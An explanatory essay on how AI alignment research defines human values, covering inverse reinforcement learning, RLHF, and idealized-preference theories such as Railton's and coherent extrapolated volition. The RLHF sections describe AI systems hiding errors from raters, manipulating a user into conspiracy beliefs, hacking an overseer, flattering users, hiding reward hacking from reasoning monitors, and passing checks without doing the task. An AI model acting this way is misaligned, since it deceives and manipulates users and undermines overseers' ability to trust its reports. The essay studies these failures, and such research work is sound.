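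Suppose a woman picks cake over salad whenever she has the choice. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What she does | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes cake | Cake |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes cake | Salad |
| Always takes cake, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Takes cake | Either |

All three pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. Most people would accept the first at once and dismiss the other two as silly, but that judgement does not come from watching her. A machine that knew only her behaviour could not rule out that it should take her cake away.

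Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever the machine does, it may harm the person at least half as much as the worst policy could under the worst reward function. They also compare their theorem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is loose, because whether the woman likes cake is a fact about her. The theorem shows a gap between facts about what she does and facts about why she does it.

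The result means that if we define her values as whatever reward function fits her behaviour, every reward function qualifies, and the definition gives incompatible answers about what she values. If we add that she always picks the highest reward, the definition gives a clear answer about cake, but we have assumed that she never acts against her values. No record of her behaviour could show that this assumption is true.

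### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The always-cake planner looks contrived, so this principle might seem to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their proof goes roughly like this:

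1. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour π. Applying p to R gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with one short extra instruction. K(π) is therefore at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. A program for π also needs only a short addition to produce a silly pair, such as "ignore the reward and do π" with a reward of zero. The complexity of this silly pair is at most K(π) plus another small constant.
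3. So the silly pair is at most slightly more complex than *any* pair that fits, including the simplest one.
4. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding or removing minus signs takes very little code, so the two pairs are about equally complex.

Step 4 is the most damaging because it means simplicity cannot reliably separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. The reversed pair need not be longer than the true one, so even a strict preference for shorter descriptions may not rule it out. In the cake example, "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest".

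The proof depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the true pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the simple operations above have short programs. Including running time in the measure of complexity does not avoid the problem. Limiting the complexity of the reward or the planner separately does not help either, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible and "pick the highest" is a very simple planner.

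They conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complex than the silly ones. They argue that it has to contain a great deal of information about when and how much a person errs. For example, in one experiment irrelevant numbers changed what people were willing to pay, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate a person's goals from her mistakes.

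The last of these arguments is weak, since people once lacked simple methods for many things they later understood. The shortest program for human behaviour might also work by representing people's real goals and biases, in which case the right pair would be among the simplest. Even then, the silly pairs would be only slightly longer, and the reversed pair could be just as short, so the proved part of the result does not depend on the conjecture.

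### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

In practice, researchers choose a planner, which they call a *behavioural model*, and hope that it is nearly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how nearly right it has to be. A machine that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee of finding the right reward if that assumption is wrong in any way. If it instead assumes that people act optimally with some noise, it can still find the best policy for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

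Neither guarantee covers a mistake about how strongly a person discounts the future. In 2022 Skalse and Abate assumed that if the machine's estimate of this discounting was close, the reward it learned would be roughly right. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that the reward can be badly wrong even when the estimate is close.

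In the documentary example, suppose the potential is −100 instead of 10. Starting the documentary now gives −88, and falling asleep after it gives 104. With γ = 0.9, the plan is still worth 5.6, so a viewer with these extreme rewards behaves just like one with the original rewards. But if the machine assumes that γ is 0.89, the documentary plan is worth 5.56 under the original rewards and 4.56 under the extreme ones, while going straight to sleep is worth 5 under both. The documentary is then the better choice under the original rewards, and going straight to sleep is better under the extreme ones. Because both viewers behave the same way, the machine infers the same reward for both, and it must be wrong about at least one of them.

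Skalse and Abate measure such errors by a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the machine is even slightly wrong about γ or about how the environment responds to actions, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. Someone who picks cake 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, and an observer could easily confuse them.

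These are worst-case results. In the example, an error of 0.01 led to a wrong decision only because the rewards were −88 and 104, and few people have such strong preferences about documentaries. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards might avoid some of the problems, but this requires being sure that the person's real reward is not among them. They do find one harmless error. Under noisy optimality, a machine can be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank policies correctly.

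*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for a person who is slightly mistaken about her goal, so that she acts exactly as if she had a reward function close to her real one. With enough data, the learned reward then does about as well in new environments as she would herself. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, whose conditions allow errors of this kind. But the result doesn't apply to the late-night viewer if she wants to sleep and keeps watching clips, because her behaviour then doesn't fit a reward function close to her real one.

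### Watching in more environments

The most direct reply to these results is to watch people in more situations, which does resolve some of the ambiguity. For example, two changes to the "surprise me" button are enough to tell the three viewers apart. If the button plays a documentary 90% of the time, Cara stops pressing it, while Ann and Beth continue. If it plays a clip 90% of the time, Beth stops.

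In the general results too, new environments supply facts that the machine lacked. Cao and colleagues showed that observing a person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. According to the 2026 survey, a 2022 proof showed that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the observed ones respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concerns a machine that chooses which environments to observe.

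However, the machine can use these facts only because it already assumes a planner. The 2026 result requires people's choices to be somewhat random in a particular way, and excludes people who always take the best action. Without any assumption about the planner, observing people in more environments does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the woman would do in every situation. If someone adds fruit to the menu or moves the cake out of reach, the planner that picks the lowest of the reversed rewards still predicts everything she does.

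*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that more data of the same kind cannot help. It considers two worlds that produce exactly the same record of a woman's behaviour. In one she would rather have cake, and in the other salad. Given the record, a machine answers "cake" with some probability q. It is then right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. A longer record doesn't remove this limit unless the two worlds start to produce different records.

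### Assumptions about human error

A second reply is to use what psychologists know about how people actually go wrong. For example, people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, and researchers have built this pattern into their models. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. So better psychology can still help, despite the worst-case theorems.

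*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI systems playing repeated games. A system that contributes little to its partner may care little about others, plan only one step ahead, or discount later benefits. The method estimates these possibilities together, so the estimate of the system's preferences reflects uncertainty about its mistakes. This is better than fixing one explanation in advance, but the method can only weigh explanations included in the model.

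One could also assume that people are mostly competent. The LessWrong forum post *reward learning summary* proposes scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn if given a random goal, and treating high-scoring planners as more likely. This counts heavily against planners that pick the lowest reward or always take cake. The assumption is also very plausible, since creatures that always defeat their own goals would not survive long. But it helps much less with the late-night viewer. A competent person who loves clips would watch them, so the assumption favours that explanation over the one in which she wants to sleep but gives in to temptation.

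A more empirical method is to study people's mistakes where their goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on behaviour in tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour. For instance, a developer could pay people for points in a game and record how they fall short. This would provide evidence about human error, but to apply it elsewhere, the developer has to assume that people go wrong about sleep and friendship in much the same way as they do in the game.

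People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as reasonable. Such assumptions may well be true, so the theorem does not rule out knowing what other people want. But this knowledge depends on more than their behaviour, and a definition that uses it has to state what else it relies on.

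### Evidence besides behaviour

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference among the things that could distinguish the two worlds, along with experiments and justified limits on which worlds are possible. If we ask the woman whether she wants cake or salad, her answer is also behaviour, so a complete record of her behaviour already includes it. A planner that picks the lowest reward could also make her say that she loves cake. Her answer is therefore evidence about her values only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so. That assumption is sensible, and much weaker than assuming that they always act on what they want.

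*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) sets out an economic method that compares people's actual choices with the probabilities they give for what they would choose in hypothetical cases. The method works even if people's hypothetical answers differ from how they would really choose, but those answers must reveal the hidden tastes that also affect their real choices. If a taste affects their choices but not their answers, the method can give wrong results.

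*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an AI system cannot separate a user's preferences from certain fixed biases just by watching her actions, and must intervene to do so. The theorem does not cover biases that change with what the user already believes, and whether observation alone could identify those is still an open question. Suppose that, as an intervention, an app asks a viewer to wait ten seconds before each clip, and she closes it. This would suggest that she watches out of impulse, but only if we already assume that a delay weakens impulses more than it weakens real preferences.

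We can learn more about a person's values by looking inside the person than by watching their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must either fold or call his bet. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and have worked out from his confidence that *he* will probably win. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

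If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to find a real difference between two planner-reward pairs that fit the same action. One version of the code would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Whoever read the code would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and a human brain has no such labels. Neuroscientists would have to find out what each part of the brain represents, partly by studying how it responds to the world and how it affects what Alice does. Even then, the result would support a functionalist definition of her values, not one based on her behaviour alone.

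## Values defined by approval

A developer can ask a person to judge the options instead of inferring what she wants from her behaviour. Most chatbot makers do this through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score well under that model.

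Under favourable assumptions, a machine can learn more from comparisons than from behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and others about a noisily optimal rater who sees everything that happened. The more she values one sequence of events over another, the more often she picks it, so how often she picks it reveals how much more she values it. With enough comparisons, the machine can work out the value of every sequence up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which plan is best.

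In that result, her ratings measure what she values. Whether they can also define her values depends on which ratings the definition refers to.

### Which ratings count

The late-night viewer's approval could mean the ratings she has actually given, but those have gaps and are open to the missing-explanation argument. It could also mean the rating she *would* give after long thought. *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on designing AI systems, uses V(a) to mean how good the human operator would consider action a "upon reflection". A formal definition of V needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection", and the second is hard to give. Years of reflection may change someone's priorities, so the definition has to specify how long the operator reflects and what happens to her during that time.

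Even without long reflection, a person's approval can depend on when she is asked. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between AI safety researchers, one debater describes a day at a theme park where queuing takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. A visitor would probably give the day a lower score if she rated each minute as it passed than if she rated the whole day that evening, and both scores would count as her approval.

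The definition also has to specify whether the person rates actions or results. A novice watching a chess program play for her would approve of a win, but she might disapprove of the queen sacrifice that led to it because she can't see its purpose. If the program needs her approval only for results, it can make good moves that she doesn't understand, but it can also use means that she would object to if she noticed them. If it needs her approval for each action, it can make only moves whose purpose she can see.

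### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, proposed building AI systems around approval of actions. He described an agent called Arthur that works for a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano offered this as a safer design, not as a definition of Hugh's values. He accepts that an ideal agent would play chess moves that are actually good, not moves that Hugh thinks are good. He also allows that Hugh might mistakenly rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, which would be impossible if approval defined value.

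Christiano argues that errors do less damage under this design. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does poor work, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might instead hide the problem so it can keep pursuing that goal. Hugh can also deal with unforeseen situations as they come up, and can approve of handing over to a better overseer, so developers don't have to settle everything in advance. These arguments support using approval as a proxy for values, and they could be right even if approval and values differ.

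The design still depends on the question Hugh answers. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a fatal crossing at −1,000, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and Arthur takes the detour. Hugh has the same opinion of the bridge in both cases and changes only the scale of his ratings.

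### Faults the rater cannot see

Suppose a rater compares two pieces of work by an AI system. A is worth 0.8 to her but looks worth 0.7 because she can't see some of its merits. B is worth 0.3 but looks worth 0.9 because it has a hidden fault. She rates B higher, so training on her ratings teaches the system to produce work like B, which is worth 0.5 less to her than A.

More ratings won't correct this if everyone sees the same thing. A better predictor of ratings won't either, because it has to predict 0.9 for B and so reproduces her mistake. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a debate about Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this point, that people's errors are regular enough for a machine to learn along with their preferences.

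A strict defender of the definition can reply that B really is worth 0.9 to her, since that is how she rated it. But suppose someone shows her the fault and she lowers her rating to 0.3. The definition now assigns two values to the same piece of work. If the defender picks the later one, he has to explain why seeing more makes a rating count for more, and this moves him toward defining values by approval under ideal conditions. The objection requires only that people's ratings depend on what they are shown, not any independent knowledge of what she values.

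Lang and colleagues prove how such errors affect what a system learns. Their rater sees part of what happened, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the worth she expects given that belief. Let G be the true worth of what happened and G_obs its worth as it appears to her. Ordinary RLHF then trains the system to make the average of G_obs as high as possible. The rater *overestimates* by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and *underestimates* by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs):

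| | True worth, G | Apparent worth, G_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose the truly best policy is not the one that looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues show that, compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one must have at least one of two faults. Either it makes the rater overestimate more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or it makes her underestimate less while lowering average G, which they call *overjustification*. This follows because G_obs always equals G + E⁺ − E⁻. The best-looking policy has a lower average G and a higher average G_obs, so either its average E⁺ is higher or its average E⁻ is lower. B has both faults. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

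In Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, the assistant learns in training to hide failures. Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the user suspects that a silent log means the assistant did no work. The assistant then learns to print long logs that she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

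If a machine knew exactly how the user forms her beliefs, it could try to infer her values from her ratings, but this doesn't always work. For example, a successful installation of the graphics software leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Her ratings therefore reveal only the average worth of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. They are consistent with both a user who dislikes hidden errors and one who likes them. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which plan is best. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

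### Changing the rater

A system can also raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates this and rates it −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates it 100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. It breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

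The obvious remedy is to specify which Bob's ratings count:

| Ratings that count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Converts him, if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Those of every possible Bob, who must all prefer the plan to inaction | Nothing |

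Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind and find that each either tends to reward influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Counting only a person's initial ratings can even reward the system for changing that person. They adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his present ambition persuades him to become a poet, then keeps him a poet even though he rates every day −10.

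They compare ordinary RLHF to counting Bob's ratings at the end, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to affect them. An answer can therefore earn a high rating by flattering its reader or sounding authoritative.

The same numbers can also describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose a child rates piano practice −100, but would rate it 100 after coming to love music. These ratings change just as Bob's do, yet few people would say that a good piano teacher is manipulating the child. Carroll and colleagues find that retelling a case without altering its mathematics can reverse people's judgement of it. This is a serious objection to any definition based only on ratings and how they change, because such a definition has to treat Bob and the child alike. A defender could add that Bob changed his mind because of misinformation. That distinction is sensible, but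 nobody can draw it from the ratings alone.

Tom Everitt and colleagues studied a more general version of the problem in 2017. In their model, every situation has a true reward, but the agent sees only a reported reward, which the situation may have corrupted. A drugged rater who gives full marks to being drugged is a corrupted source. If each situation is the only source of information about its own reward, the agent can't tell a wonderful situation from a corrupted one. It may be able to if other situations also provide information, such as when someone asks the rater about the drug before she takes it.

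Approval-directed agents can use a similar check. Suppose Arthur can either wait or hack Hugh's mind, and Hugh would give these ratings:

| | Waiting | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hugh after a hack | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will receive compares 0.6 for waiting with 1 for hacking, and hacks. If it instead uses the ratings Hugh would give as he is now, it compares 0.6 with 0, and waits. But the developer has to specify which version of Hugh the agent should use. Suppose Arthur only predicts what Hugh will say later, and thinks there is a chance p that Hugh will have been hacked by then. It expects a rating of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.1p for waiting and p for hacking. If p is more than 0.4, hacking has the higher expected rating just because Arthur thinks it is likely enough that it will hack Hugh.

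### Pooling several raters

Developers usually train a chatbot on ratings from many people. These people disagree, but standard training gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that these scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

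Suppose three raters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third:

| | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 to 6, although three of the five raters prefer A to B.

The reason is how training fits the scores. If u(X) is the score of X, the model predicts that a rater prefers X to Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(u(Y) − u(X))). When raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it also has more total wins, which is what a Borda count measures. For these five raters, the fitted scores are about 0.30 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts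 that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

A company that wants to avoid annoying its users might reasonably choose B, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five raters rank A last. But B wins only because the developers included C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have won by three votes to two. A chatbot's answer can therefore depend on which rejected drafts the developers happened to include, which has nothing to do with what the raters value. As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. Developers can then tell from a wide spread that a single score conceals a disagreement.

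### Flattery and hidden shortcuts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users too much. The following month, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that was keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it because users who tried it seemed to like it. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

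Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that people approve of flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Someone who defines values by approval could reply that these people valued reassurance more than reconciliation, and the ratings can't rule that out. But if the participants were mistaken, their approval rewarded the mistake.

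In one training run at Google, a penalty for *reward hacking* (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this example of penalising a visible sign of a fault to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

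Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training with a penalty on visible reasoning, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a good guide to how often it took shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

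This was one small run, not part of any production model, and the penalty was not a human rating. Still, the result fits an earlier finding. A year and a half before, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of its misbehaviour in place and taught it to hide its intent. In both cases, someone who judged the models by their written reasoning would have overestimated their improvement.

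Newer models cheat less on some tests. A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, covered in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, measures how often AI agents pass a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models did so at least 10% of the time. So training doesn't have to produce this kind of cheating, at least where the testers know what to look for. The benchmark doesn't test whether people's ratings match what they value.

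### Better-informed raters and step-by-step approval

The most direct way to deal with hidden faults is to help raters see more. Developers can give them full logs, more time, or another AI system that points out problems. Since thorough checks are expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many cheap ratings. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did. This requires getting the system to reveal the information it has in terms people understand, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

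In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a way to make a model's written reasoning more useful to whoever checks it. They reward reasoning that carries information about the model's output, and they use no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor.

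Better information helps with B's hidden fault, and it may help Bob if someone warns him what the system is doing. But it doesn't determine whether his earlier or later ratings should count.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), a method aimed at plans that unfold over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that come later. Under MONA, each step receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's advance judgement of how useful the step is likely to be. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its program would pass. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit when the program later passed, so training no longer encouraged easy tests.

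MONA would also protect Bob. Exposing him to conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step, and the later ratings of 100 no longer count towards that step. The drawback, which Christiano accepted for Arthur, is that the system gives up good plans if the overseer can't see their point.

Step-by-step approval doesn't prevent influence that raises ratings immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a high rating now but makes users trust the system less later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. An overseer who foresaw the loss of trust could give clickbait a lower rating, but flattery is harder to catch because it can win over the overseer within a single answer.

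The disagreement among the five raters is a different kind of problem. If three still preferred A and two still preferred B after seeing everything and judging each step separately, pooling their rankings would still put B first.

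## What people would want if better informed

Someone who leaves an apple because she thinks it is wax makes the same kind of mistake as a rater who gives high marks to work with a hidden fault. Both want sensible things but are missing a fact. If we define what people value by their choices or ratings, we count such mistakes as part of their values. The natural fix is to ask what they would have chosen or approved if they had known the missing fact. The late-night viewer already knows that she is tired, so a fact won't help her, but people use a similar fix when they ask what she would want after a good night's sleep.

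*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends starting from ideal preferences rather than people's current desires. A powerful machine that tries to satisfy people's desires as fully as possible might rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground, because that could be easier than building a world that suits the desires they have now. People's desires also conflict, and no world can satisfy contradictory wishes.

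Theories of this kind share a general form:

X is valuable for a person if and only if she would want X under conditions C.

C might include knowing the facts, imagining them vividly and thinking without errors. A person can then be wrong about what is valuable for her, even though the standard comes entirely from her own psychology.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives several cases that this kind of definition is meant to handle. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring if he knew. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it if he pictured those lives vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Only Alfred is plainly mistaken about a fact, so "better informed" loosely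 covers several different changes to a person.

Defining values this way also shifts the subject slightly, from what people value now to what they would value if better informed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. What he would want after the conversation may be a better guide for someone who wants to help him, but it does not describe what he values now.

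### Lewis and Railton

In Lewis's dispositional theory, C is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing being valued. To find out whether a life of learning is a value, someone should imagine living it in as much detail as she can and notice whether she desires to desire it. If her imagination falls short of full acquaintance, her reaction is only evidence about whether that life is a value. Lewis wrote about what "we" would be disposed to value, but he allowed that people's dispositions might differ.

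Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear liquids would make him better. The adviser is Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's account, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

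Railton adds that certain facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, explain Lonnie-Plus's answer. Those facts hold whether or not Lonnie-Plus exists, just as a room has a temperature even if no perfectly accurate thermometer exists.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea to AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's *decision*, and says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B.

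Here the gap between the two is small. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what program a very powerful AI should run. A Fred who could answer would have studied for years and given up many of his beliefs, and today's Fred might not recognise him. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far such an extrapolation can be trusted:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.
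- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't.

The *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind is, roughly, what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. An AI guided by it would act on these wishes only where they are predictable and largely agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%.

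Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less certainty to hold back than to act. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Arbital's account of the theory for a single person also deals with the kind of influence that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If a pill would make you want to commit murder, taking it would not make murder right for you, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of the mind you actually have when you use the word. A machine that followed this definition could gain nothing by changing people, since its target would stay the same. The drawback is that a great deal depends on when somebody fixes the target.

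### Christiano's formula

Lewis, Railton and Yudkowsky all state their conditions in ordinary language. Rewriting those conditions in symbols doesn't help if the hard part stays in words, as "upon reflection" did in the definition of approval.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace such phrases with mathematics. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them. Christiano's definition works roughly as follows:

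1. Let H be a mathematical description of one particular person's brain, which fixes how she would respond to any input. In principle, a brute-force search could find the model that best explains scans of her brain.
2. Let T be an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and speed, which runs whatever programs H writes and shows her the results.
3. H and T interact for as long as H likes. She can make herself pleasant surroundings, create copies of herself for company, and simulate worlds like Earth.
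4. Eventually the process outputs a number, U, and the AI acts to make U as large as possible.

The AI's actions can affect U because H may simulate our world, with the AI in it, and output a high number if things there go well. The AI can't run this process, but it only needs to reason about what the process would output, as mathematicians prove things about calculations too long to carry out. For example, if the AI works out that H would hate to see people tortured, it can conclude that torturing people would lower U.

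None of these four steps uses the word "value" or a synonym. Christiano claimed only that his was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. In his LessWrong summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, he says that nobody should run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition allows people to raise precise objections.

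Readers raised several problems. H might go mad, or amuse herself for ever. Christiano pointed out that once she realised she was in a hypothetical situation, she might change her mind about how much people in such situations matter. If she is selfish at heart, she might make the AI serve her simulated self and neglect everyone outside the simulation. If she ran a program that never finished, U could be left without a value. Christiano would let H run programs with a time limit of, say, a million years, but he also wanted her to be able to run longer ones, so the limit could not apply to every program.

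One commenter asked what would happen if the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the brain scans instead of the scans. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from data but practically impossible to reverse. An imaginary search with unlimited computing power could still recover the scans, so the new definition would pick out the same H and the same U. But a real AI that had only the new definition could not work out that H dislikes torture. Two definitions can therefore be exact and agree in every case even though only one of them is usable. The commenter suspected that the original might also be too hard to use, at least for an AI with limited computing power.

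*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply on the same forum, objects that Christiano formalised only how to hand the problem to simulated people, who still have to work out how to extrapolate anyone's values. This is true. U is still just as exact, but it is right only if H and her helpers do that work well.

### When the condition changes the answer

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake he called the *conditional fallacy*. Someone commits it by defining a fact in terms of what would happen if some condition held, and overlooking that meeting the condition would change the fact.

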